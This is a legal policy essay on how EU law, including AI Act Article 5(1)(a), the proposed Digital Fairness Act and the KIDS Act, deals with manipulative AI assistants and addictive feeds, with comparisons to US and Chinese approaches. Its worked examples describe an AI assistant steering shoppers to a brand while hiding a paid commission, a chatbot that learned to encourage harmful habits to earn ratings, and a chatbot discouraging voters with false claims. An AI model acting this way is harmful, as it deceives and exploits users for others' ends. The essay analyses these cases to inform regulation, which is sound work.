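American courts have had to apply old rules on nuisances, publishing and speech to modern feeds, but the European Union has a law written for AI. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation, but only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

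On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a second law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would restrict many manipulative and addictive designs without requiring proof of that much harm. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or reject it.

### Washing powder for two euros more

Suppose 20 million people ask an AI assistant which washing powder to buy. If it answered neutrally, 30% would buy a certain brand. But the brand's owner pays the assistant's developer a commission, and the developer instructs the assistant to favour the brand without mentioning the payment. The assistant now praises the brand and emphasises small but real faults in the others, and 55% buy it. The brand costs €2 more than an equally good powder, so the 5 million extra buyers lose €10 million in total but only €2 each.

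To fine the developer under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would have to establish every element of the ban. The system must use either a subliminal technique, which works beyond a person's consciousness, or a "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" one. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025), which don't bind courts, explain these terms. Roughly, a technique is manipulative if it aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, for example by exploiting a cognitive bias. The assistant probably meets this definition because, although everything it tells shoppers is true, it hides the commission and exploits their trust in advice that looks impartial.

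The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. An effect is enough, so a regulator needn't prove that anyone wanted to distort behaviour, and under the act's preamble nobody need have intended the harm either. The word "purposefully" still suggests that the technique itself must involve some intent, but it has a broad meaning under the guidelines. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback that rewards them, and the ban can apply even if the developer never wanted this. It could cover a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which learned to encourage harmful habits in a few gullible users because those users' ratings rewarded it.

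The distortion must also work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. This excludes lawful persuasion, which the guidelines describe as open about its aims and respectful of people's autonomy. The assistant conceals the one fact that would have made shoppers discount its advice, so the impairment is probably appreciable. A regulator could use a controlled comparison to show that about 5 million people made a different decision, but nobody can tell which of the 11 million people who bought the brand would have bought it anyway.

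Finally, there must be significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, to the person, to someone else or to a group. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. According to the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe, widespread and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are.

Two euros is a trivial loss for almost anyone. A regulator could argue that €10 million is a significant loss to a group of 5 million people, because the article mentions groups and the guidelines mention scale. But scale may only mean that a serious harm is worse when more people suffer it, and the wording doesn't settle whether millions of trivial losses can add up to a significant one. The preamble also covers harms that accumulate over time, which helps the regulator's case if the assistant steers the same people repeatedly. Losing €2 on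 each of three purchases a week adds up to €312 a year, a serious loss for a poor household.

The developer might also have created the bias by accident, by testing several versions of the assistant and keeping whichever earned the most commission.

| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | Developer ordered the bias | Bias emerged from revenue tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably met | Doubtful, though the guidelines help |
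| Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Met | Effect only, which is enough |
| Appreciably impaired ability to decide | Probably met | Probably met |
| A decision people would not otherwise have made | Met for about 5 million people | Met for about 5 million people |
| Significant harm | Doubtful | Doubtful |

### The dispute over "significant harm"

While the act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to its harm requirement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They pointed out that harm can build up without any single event serious enough to cross a threshold, which makes it hard to prove. The draft covered only physical and psychological harm to individuals. Legislators later added harm to groups, and the preamble now mentions financial and cumulative harm, so the final text partly answers the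 criticism, although legislators also added a requirement that the harm be significant.

*Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argued for a wider idea of harm that includes lost time and interference with a person's right to an unmanipulated opinion. This would make a big difference for feeds and chatbots, since most experiments on them have measured time and opinions. If a feed takes half an hour a day from someone, or a writing assistant shifts her view of the death penalty, the result is hard to describe as physical, psychological or financial harm.

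But there is a good argument for keeping a high threshold in this ban. It applies to any AI system that a company sells or uses in the EU, and it carries the highest fines in the act. Nearly all marketing tries to change what people buy, and plenty of it exploits biases. Without a threshold, the ban might cover an online shop that lists its most profitable products first. To prevent this, the preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't harmful manipulation in themselves.

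The threshold is also easier to accept if other laws deal with smaller harms, and EU consumer law already does to some extent. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans misleading and aggressive practices by businesses. A practice can be misleading if it hides its commercial purpose and is likely to lead the average consumer to a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that she wouldn't otherwise have made. The directive sets no minimum loss. The washing-powder assistant therefore very probably breaks EU consumer law, even if the brand costs only two cents more.

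### From a directive to a regulation

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), numbered COM(2026) 1100, would repeal the 2005 directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation. Because a regulation applies directly in every member state, one text would replace the 27 national laws that implement the directive. The act would also add rules on subjects such as manipulative interfaces, addictive design, influencers and personalized prices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the act's title is misleading, because the act would also govern unfair practices in physical shops.

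According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the change also matters because the Commission wants to investigate some infringements itself and can only enforce rules that apply directly. A separate bill in the same package would give it the necessary powers. For infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. In cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

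### The ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would forbid any business to design, organize or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer law or data protection law already covers.

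A regulator would also have a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, adds false low-stock claims and pre-ticked extras. The regulator would only have to show that a company had used one of these practices, without proving its effect on consumers.

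The Commission could add practices to the digital part of the blacklist by itself, through a delegated act. This would help the list keep up with new tricks, since a company can redesign its app in a week and a new law takes years. Sibony and colleagues want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, including the part on offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a legal dispute over whether the proposed power is already too broad, because the EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new outright ban might count as one.

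The washing-powder case looks much simpler under Article 10 than under the AI Act. A regulator would argue that hiding the commission was likely to deceive shoppers or distort their economic behaviour, and wouldn't have to quantify anyone's loss. The ban also has no word like "purposefully", so it should matter little whether the developer ordered the bias or produced it by accident.

The developer could object that a chatbot's advice is content rather than part of an interface, and might win that argument, since the blacklisted practices that commentators describe are mostly tricks with buttons, boxes and notices. But the ban on misleading omissions, which would carry over from the 2005 directive, doesn't depend on the interface. A harder case would be an assistant that disclosed the commission and then dwelt on the rivals' faults. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than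 half of the participants chose a sponsored book even with labels and a warning. A regulator might have to run a similar experiment to show that a labelled recommendation was still likely to manipulate.

The proposal has separate rules for AI shopping agents, which may place orders themselves. These rules are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of first reactions (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the law professor Christoph Busch calls the rules especially important and says he thinks they fill a gap left by the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

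### Staying on an app as a decision

Consumer law was mainly written for people who buy things, but users of a free feed may never buy anything. Article 3(3) of the proposal would make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues say this confirms an interpretation of the directive that had emerged over the years. Stating it explicitly would still make it harder for a company to argue that consumer law doesn't apply to a free product.

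Suppose a man is about to close a video app when a false notice appears: "3 friends are watching now." He stays for another half-hour. He has spent no money, and the lost time would hardly count as significant harm under the AI Act. Under the proposal, however, his decision to stay would be a transactional decision influenced by a false claim, and the fake notice might be on the blacklist anyway.

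A feed that holds his attention without deceiving him is harder to challenge this way, because the regulator would still need to identify something unfair about how the app kept him using it. If every successful attempt to keep a user counted as a distortion, good films and absorbing games would be unlawful too.

### Off switches for addictive features

Article 17 would address this problem by requiring services to let people disable particular features that companies design to encourage compulsive use, or can reasonably foresee will encourage it. Examples include autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and some interactions with AI. The Commission could add more features by delegated act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Digital Fairness Act and the proposed law for children, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts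 to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The features would be on unless a user turned them off. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered requiring companies to disable attention-maximizing features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, gave another reason. She accepted that addictive design can harm adults, but said many adults like features such as streaks for exercising or learning a language. She promised that the off switch would have to be "very visible".

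Virkkunen is right that the same feature can help one person and trap another. A streak serves someone's stated preference when it helps them keep a promise to practise Spanish. But this is a weak argument for having such features on by default, since anyone who wanted a streak could turn it on. The point also applies less well to endless scrolling, which few people use to keep a resolution.

Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. She mainly objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves against practices that companies deliberately design, test and profit from. In its February position paper, *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had asked for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported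 EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in to such features, but the Commission rejected that option. The figure doesn't measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and the question excluded anyone who opposed action.

Experiments on social media use support part of this objection. The screen-time limits that Allcott and colleagues tested probably worked partly because surveys guided people through setting them and most people had to wait before they could override them. If users had to find an off switch deep in a menu themselves, most would probably never use it, and a switch they could reverse with a single tap late at night would help them less. Article 17 could work fairly well if apps had to ask about each feature at sign-up and delay any changes to the settings.

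Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament who will negotiate the bill for her group, fears that asking everyone would create another "stupid cookie banner", according to Ströbele Romero. People would have to accept or refuse a list of addictive features each time they opened a new site or app, and many would click whatever made the list disappear. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries about the political effect, because companies made cookie consent difficult to get through and the resulting frustration became an argument for weakening privacy law. Turning the features off by default would avoid most of these prompts. Companies would then have a strong reason to keep asking users to turn them on, but the blacklist's ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision should limit that.

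She also asks how Article 17 relates to the general ban on manipulative interfaces. A company might argue that a feature can't be manipulative if users can turn it off. Legislators could rule out this argument by stating that an off switch is no defence under Article 10.

Commentators' examples of features under Article 17 mostly concern how content keeps arriving and don't include ranking by engagement. An adult who turned off autoplay and endless scrolling might still get one sad video after another, though she would have to press a button for each batch. Less than a week before it proposed the act, the Commission had accused TikTok's recommender of drawing people into rabbit holes. Ströbele Romero reports that Domínguez de Olazábal asked why similar practices across the digital economy should remain without equally clear rules.

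### Where harm remains in the proposal

The new rules differ in what a regulator would have to prove.

| Provision | What a regulator would have to show | Is harm part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, general ban | The interface is likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort economic behaviour | No |
| Blacklist of interface designs | The company used a listed practice | No |
| Article 12, personalized advertising | The company targeted someone it knew to be a minor, or used sensitive data such as health | No |
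| Article 13, personalized prices | The price was reasonably likely to cause harm to someone the company knew to be a minor or vulnerable | Yes |
| Article 17, addictive features | The feature encourages compulsive use and users can't turn it off | Not directly |

Article 13 forbids prices based on profiling only if they are "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Suppose the assistant's developer sold the washing powder itself and charged €2 more to people whose messages suggested that they never compared prices. Article 13 wouldn't forbid this for most adults. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, Meineck (2026) objects that businesses could still charge people more because they seem well-off, and would prefer a ban on all surcharges based on tracking and profiling.

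If one of the customers had told the assistant that she had just lost her husband and couldn't think straight, the article might protect her. It doesn't require significant harm, so €2 could be enough, though the developer would surely argue that such a small amount isn't really harm. The developer would also have to know with reasonable certainty that she was vulnerable. The proposal doesn't oblige businesses to process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable, which protects privacy but also lets a business lower its legal risk by not checking.

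The 2005 directive's definition of vulnerability refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that online vulnerability depends on the situation, since money trouble, tiredness or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure, and companies can detect these states and adapt to them. Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, said that most people can be deceived online and that "we are all at risk". If they are right, protecting only a vulnerable minority is a poor way to regulate personalization, and a rule that applied to everyone would be simpler.

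CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objects that the definition is already too wide (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). It warns that businesses might have to monitor users' behaviour and process sensitive information to discover addictions or financial distress, which would conflict with data protection law. The objection is weak for personalized prices and advertising, because the articles on both expressly rule out any duty to collect more data. It is stronger for the general rules on unfairness, which would hold businesses responsible for vulnerabilities they could reasonably foresee.

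The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities in its impact assessment. Article 12 doesn't include the broader ban. Outside the protected categories, advertisers could still sort adults by income or shopping habits, and a Commission official told journalists that personalized advertising remained a "lawful business model".

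### Old law, new law or better enforcement

Companies also dispute that the EU needs a new act. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) told the Commission that existing law already explicitly addressed manipulative design, addictive features and subscription traps, among other practices. Apple, Google and TikTok made much the same argument in the consultation, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They have a point about the washing-powder case, which the 2005 directive very probably forbids already. The new act would mainly make such conduct easier to prove and punish.

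But ease of proof matters a great deal. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often forbids manipulative designs, but says that making regulators prove unfairness case by case hasn't stopped these designs from spreading. BEUC, the European consumer organization, supports the proposal and calls the 2005 directive a safety net that needed reworking. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, it cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one manipulative design on 97% of the most popular websites and apps.

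CCIA Europe, by contrast, wants the EU to enforce its current rules first. It expects consumer, data protection and market surveillance authorities to oversee the same practices under different laws. That is a real risk for AI assistants, because authorities could take an interest in the same hidden commission under both the AI Act and consumer law. To reduce the overlap, the proposal gives precedence to laws such as the Digital Services Act where both apply. Busch's first impression is that the proposal fits well into the existing framework. Better enforcement and clearer rules aren't really alternatives, since the blacklist and the Commission's new powers are both meant to improve enforcement.

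The most concrete industry complaint is about nagging. Alexandre Roure of CCIA Europe says the ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on two-step login, check a security warning or review privacy settings. Legislators could easily exempt security messages, but a blacklist treats helpful and manipulative reminders alike unless its drafters anticipate the difference.

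The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people, though the losses aren't spread evenly and the total depends heavily on how one values an hour of scrolling. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the damage the act addresses consists of individual losses that few people would call significant.

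The act would not change anything soon, because it would apply only 12 months after it entered into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes that period as short for redesigning interfaces across the consumer internet. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which the act would fully bind businesses by 2030 at the latest.

### Stricter rules for children

The Commission has proposed much firmer design rules for minors. Ströbele Romero reports that the EU KIDS Act, presented on 17 September 2026, would ban the addictive features that adults would only be able to turn off. According to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, the act would also bar children under 13 from having social media accounts and set 15 as the minimum age for opening one's own. Children aged 13 and 14 could use only "mini accounts" that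 their parents create, with restricted contacts and at most an hour of screen time a day.

The bill would also switch off AI chatbots for minors and allow fines of up to 6%, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*. Platforms would also have to build safety into the design of their products and services, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Like the Digital Fairness Act, the bill needs approval from Parliament and the member states.

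Article 28 of the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors' privacy, safety and security, and the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines in 2025 on what those measures might be (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The KIDS Act would replace some of the judgment involved in applying this general duty with fixed requirements. For example, a regulator could check whether a 14-year-old's account stops after an hour without having to decide whether a second hour would have harmed her.

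Rules that apply only to minors require a way to identify who is a minor, a problem the judge in New Mexico also faced. EDRi warns that such rules would bring age checks to more and more services. It argues that the EU should ban a practice for all users if it harms people of all ages, and reserve special protection for cases where children need it.

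## Why rules that require harm fit these cases badly

A rule that applies only after harm generally needs an identifiable victim, an injury that the law recognizes, a cause, a responsible party and a remedy. When a careless driver breaks a cyclist's leg, all five are easy to identify, and the remedy is money for the hospital bill and lost wages. Cases involving feeds and chatbots are rarely this clear, but the reasons vary, and legislators could deal with some of them without dropping the requirement of harm.

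*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) describes three obstacles for people harmed by AI systems. They often can't tell that a system affected them, let alone prove it (the knowledge gap problem). The harm may be too small to justify a challenge (the threshold problem). People may also accept a practice because they benefit from it, even though it affects others too (the egocentrism problem).

### Small losses and average effects

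The threshold problem has some well-known solutions. Victims can sue together, a regulator can sue on their behalf, or a legislature can set a fixed penalty for each violation, like the one the New Mexico jury applied to Meta.

A harm-based rule can also count small losses together. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a practice as unfair only if the injury to consumers is substantial, isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits, and couldn't reasonably have been avoided by consumers. The FTC's 1980 policy statement excludes trivial and speculative harms, but under one of its footnotes, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The €10 million loss to shoppers in the washing-powder example would be more likely to qualify under this test than under the AI Act's test of significant harm. For feeds, the bigger obstacle is showing that consumers couldn't reasonably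 have avoided the injury, since a company can point out that nobody has to open the app.

Proving that a feed caused someone's harm is harder than proving the harm. Suppose 10% of teenagers would be depressed without a certain feed, and 12% are depressed with it. Among 100,000 teenage users, 12,000 are depressed. If the feed prevented no cases, it caused 2,000 of them, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that it caused any one teenager's depression is one in six, and civil courts usually require a chance greater than one in two. If the statistics are the only evidence, all 12,000 would lose in court, and the company would pay nothing for the 2,000 cases its feed caused.

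More generally, if a feed multiplies the rate of some harm by r, the chance that it caused any given case is

(r − 1) / r,

which is more than one half only if the feed more than doubles the rate. On a bell-shaped distribution, a rise from 10% to 12% takes a shift of about 0.11 standard deviations, and a rise to 20% takes 0.44. The experiments in which adults left Facebook or Instagram found improvements of less than 0.1. Individual claims that rested on effects of that size would nearly always fail.

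A state can avoid this problem by suing on behalf of the whole population, because it can prove that there were 2,000 extra cases without identifying the people affected. Average effects therefore hinder individual victims more than harm-based law in general. But someone still has to establish the average effect by comparing exposed people with similar people who weren't exposed, and such people hardly exist outside experiments. Teenagers who avoid Instagram differ from those who use it, and can still be affected through classmates who do. Turning a feed off doesn't create an unexposed group either, since X users kept following the accounts they had followed while it was on.

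The company can run the experiment, but under a harm-based rule it may not want the results. Legislators could change that incentive by requiring the largest platforms to keep a comparison group, or by presuming harm when a company could have measured a foreseeable effect and chose not to.

Smuha also raises the problem of "many hands". Several developers may have built parts of a system, many employees may have influenced how a company uses it, and many organizations may use similar systems at once. Smuha thinks it is virtually impossible to find the problematic cause in such a network. That seems too pessimistic for feeds, where one company sets the weights. The judge in New Mexico held Meta responsible for its contribution even though other platforms had contributed. He had more trouble with the remedy and refused to order changes to the algorithm.

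### Harm to something people share

Smuha distinguishes three kinds of harm, using the example of a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A man who faces discrimination because of it suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to everyone in his position. Societal harm is damage to everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its members equally. It affects even people the system never scans.

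The same distinction applies to persuasion. Suppose a chatbot uses false claims about long queues to talk some people out of voting. Each of them loses one vote, which almost certainly wouldn't have decided the election, but their party loses all of those votes. Everyone else, including people who have never used the chatbot, gets a less trustworthy election, but they would struggle to sue because none of them has suffered an injury different from anyone else's.

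Each person's share of a societal harm is tiny and hard to describe, which makes it difficult for anyone to bring a case. This is true even if, as a sceptic might argue, societal harm is just the sum of individual losses, so that counting it separately counts them twice.

Measurement is a more serious difficulty. Smuha accepts that damage to an interest like the rule of law is harder to monitor than an oil spill, and suggests dividing such interests into more concrete parts. For public debate, one part might be how much news people see. In 2023, for example, X's algorithmic feed contained much less news than its chronological feed. A regulator could track that figure without identifying any misinformed users, but it would then have to decide how much news is enough, which isn't a neutral question.

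Some of the harm may occur even if the system changes nobody's mind. If people believe that algorithms have programmed their opponents, they have less reason to argue with those opponents or to accept losing an election to them. But a company whose feed had no such effect could reasonably deny responsibility for this harm, and critics who exaggerate the power of algorithms would deserve some of the blame.

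### Consent

Smuha points out that even a user who reads and understands what she is agreeing to can't consent for the other people her data will affect, though accepting a platform's terms and coming back to it looks like consent. Suppose one user in five lets a company track everything she watches. The company can train a model on those users' data and apply it to the rest, using only the data about them that it needs to run the service, so they gain little privacy by refusing.

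Users also lose something by leaving, as did the students who wanted to be paid to give up TikTok on their own. Sunstein, in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, describes goods that many people buy while wishing they didn't exist, including certain social media platforms, and calls this manipulation by peer pressure. That stretches the word "manipulation", because much of the pressure comes from other users, who aren't trying to manipulate anyone. But it is a good reply to the argument that users have accepted any harm they could avoid by leaving. A regulator could consider what users lose by leaving when deciding whether an injury was reasonably avoidable, so a harm-based rule could address this problem too.

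### Which preferences should judge the change

If a system changes what someone wants, it isn't clear whether her old or new preferences should determine if it harmed her. In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) defends the idea that nudges should make people better off in their own judgment, and tests it on hard cases. In one, Gretchen knowingly eats high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria and likes them a lot. Her employer then makes salad and fruit the most visible options. She starts choosing them, and likes them a lot too.

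The employer has steered her away from meals she enjoyed if we judge by her old tastes, but has done her a favour if we judge by her new ones. If it later put the pies back in front and she came to love them again, she would approve of that change too, going by her latest tastes.

This is a problem for the law because courts usually measure an injury by comparing someone's position with the one she would otherwise have been in. That comparison can show what Gretchen would have eaten, but not whether to judge the meals by her old tastes or her new ones. She is also unlikely to sue, because she has nothing to complain about until her tastes change, and by then she no longer wants to complain. In general, people become less likely to sue the more thoroughly a system changes what they want.

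Her approval afterwards is weak evidence anyway. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A feed might therefore win some approval for almost anything it got people to try.

Sunstein recognizes the danger, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. He answers that people's own judgment still rules out changes they dislike afterwards. For other changes, one can look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same ambiguity in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever option they chose. They think comparing welfare directly may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such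 different lives can be compared.

The ambiguity doesn't arise in every case. A smoker who wants to quit, sees a graphic warning, quits and is glad has the same preference before and after. In an informal online survey of about 200 people, Sunstein found that 70% thought they had some problem with self-control. Compulsive scrollers often want to stop too, so a court could call the scrolling harmful without choosing between their old and new preferences. But someone who became more conservative after switching on X's algorithm presumably thinks the new opinions are correct, and a court that called them an injury would be taking a political side.

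### Manipulation as a wrong in itself

The law could avoid this problem by treating manipulation as wrong whatever its results. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons for objecting to it. The first, which comes from Kant and doesn't depend on results, is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The second, which does depend on results, is that manipulation reduces welfare by replacing the choices of people who probably know their own lives best with those of outsiders who know less.

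The argument about welfare also fits recommenders awkwardly, since a company may have a better record of someone's habits than she does. The bigger problem is that the company uses the record for its own ends. Sunstein (2015) made this point about manipulators in general in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, noting that the choices they produce might promote the manipulator's welfare instead of the chooser's.

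Some legal claims don't require proof of damage. A landowner can sue a trespasser who has broken nothing, and English courts can cancel a contract that one party obtained by undue influence even if its terms were fair. Posner (2015) argues in *The law, economics, and psychology of manipulation* that an anti-manipulation principle is buried in the common law, the law judges have built up through their decisions. But in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), Sunstein said that no legal system recognizes a right not to be manipulated. Both could be correct, since several narrow rules against manipulation don't amount to a general right.

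Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, proposes creating such a right and recommends first prohibiting the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. He compares these to theft. The right might be extended to an assistant that hides its commission on washing powder, but it would be unlikely to reach a feed that ranks posts by predicted replies, because much of what feeds do may not be manipulation.

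### The case for requiring harm

Sunstein himself warns that a legal right against manipulation could be vague and overbroad. Philosophers still disagree about whether nagging is manipulation, so companies could hardly know what a general ban required. An official who disliked a platform could find something manipulative in almost any interface. Under a harm requirement, the official would have to show that the practice did damage.

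Most influence is ordinary. Parents, friends, charities and advertisers all try to change what people want. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health programmes do so deliberately, and that many people think they should. Without a test of harm, a regulator would need another way to tell good influence from bad, and might use its own preferences.

Speech needs protection too. In the interview, Sunstein argued that AI systems have no free speech rights but the people who make and use them do, and that American courts presume content-based restrictions are invalid. He wanted "a lot of room for free tweeting" and wouldn't restrict speech far beyond existing categories such as libel and fraud. A government could use a law against harmless but effective persuasion to silence its opponents.

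Regulators have gone too far before. In the 1970s, the FTC used its power over unfair practices to act against what it considered violations of public policy, and in 1978 its staff proposed banning television advertising aimed at children too young to understand it. *FTC Consumer Protection at 100* (Beales and Muris, 2015), written by two former FTC officials, calls the decade disastrous and says the agency tried to become the second most powerful legislature in Washington. Congress was alarmed, and in 1980 the agency adopted its injury test, which became law in 1994. But according to a 2003 speech published by the FTC, the agency then overcorrected and hardly used the power at all in the 1990s.

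One of Facebook's experiments gives another reason for caution. Chronological feeds didn't detectably reduce polarization, and they showed people more untrustworthy content. A legislator who was sure in 2020 that ranked feeds were polarizing Americans might have required chronological ones.

These are good reasons to demand evidence before making a rule, but much weaker reasons to demand proof of harm every time someone breaks it. Legislators can use crash statistics to set a speed limit, and the police can then fine a driver who hit nobody. Drivers know the limit in advance, officers have little room to impose their own tastes, and legislators can change a limit that turns out to be pointless. A ban on fake low-stock claims has the same advantages. A general ban on manipulation has few of them, so vagueness is a good objection to broad standards of that kind, but not to specific design rules.

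### What the alternatives would require

Legislators have several alternatives, and could combine them.

| Approach | What an enforcer must prove | Who could enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-based rule | Injury, cause and responsibility | Victims, regulators or states | The harm is real but too diffuse to prove |
| Design rule | The product has a banned feature or lacks a required one | Regulators, often just by using the app | Companies find substitutes, and users lose features they liked |
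| Duty of loyalty | The company put its own interests ahead of the user's | Users or regulators | Nobody agrees what loyalty requires |
| Audits and researcher access | The company failed to assess a risk or share data | Regulators, with researchers' help | Companies produce reports and change nothing |
| Limit on induced change | Preferences moved too far from a baseline | Regulators with access to company data | The baseline is disputed, or the limit blocks good changes |
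| User-chosen ranking | The company offers no usable choice | Regulators or users | Most people keep the default |

Lawyers and doctors owe their clients and patients a duty of loyalty, and the law professor Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for companies that hold people's data. It would suit AI assistants better than feeds. An assistant that hides a commission is much like a financial adviser who takes secret payments, and a regulator could prove disloyalty by proving the payment and the concealment. An ad-funded feed openly serves both users and advertisers, and it is hard to say how much viewing time a loyal company would aim for. The duty also doesn't solve the baseline problem, because a company could be loyal to what Gretchen wants now or to what she wanted last year.

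Smuha takes environmental law as a model for audits, since pollution can also build up slowly and harm people who never notice it. EU law requires major projects to have their environmental effects assessed in advance, and the public can comment. An independent agency publishes environmental data, and people can request information from public authorities or challenge their decisions without showing that they were harmed themselves. Smuha recommends similar measures for AI, including public impact assessments and independent audits.

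The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments and gives researchers access to platform data. TikTok's thin assessment of its rabbit holes shows that a company can complete a risk assessment without learning much. Audits don't change a feed by themselves, but they could give legislators the evidence needed to write sensible design rules.

A limit on induced change would bring back much of the difficulty of proving harm, because a regulator would have to estimate how a system had changed people compared with some alternative. Preferences are also hard to measure. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them.

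Giving users a choice of ranking is easier to enforce, but may achieve little. X offered a chronological feed in a separate tab in 2023, yet most participants in the experiment had been using the algorithmic default. Some surely preferred it, but others may never have thought about the choice. Brown argues that users should be able to control recommenders and see why items were recommended, partly because an unexplained feed can mislead people about themselves. A woman who gets one sad video after another might conclude that she is an unhappy person, when the software is only responding to a few long pauses in her scrolling.

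### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, impose duties that don't depend on proof that a user suffered harm. Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 17 requires services to let people switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and delete the labels used to target them. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

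In August 2022 the regulator published a first list of 30 algorithms registered under the rules, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, with short descriptions of each. In November 2024 it and three other agencies began a campaign, which lasted until February 2025, and told platforms to correct several faults, including "information cocoons", or feeds that keep showing people the same kind of content. The need for a campaign more than two years after the rules took effect suggests that the rules hadn't solved the problem. The maximum fine under them is 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, which is trivial for a large platform, although officials can also order a service to suspend updates.

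Registrations and campaigns show that officials are active, but they don't show that feeds have improved. The sleep reminders that backfired appeared on a large Chinese video platform in spring 2022, around the time the rules took effect. A ban on encouraging addiction doesn't specify how engineers can comply, and even a well-meaning company may need experiments to find out whether it has complied.

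The Chinese rules also confirm the fear that regulators will impose their own tastes. Article 6 requires services to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", a phrase officials use for uplifting content in line with the Communist Party's message. Another country could copy the off switch without Article 6, but it would still need courts or other independent bodies to supervise the regulator, because officials who can inspect a feed for addictive design can also inspect it for political content.
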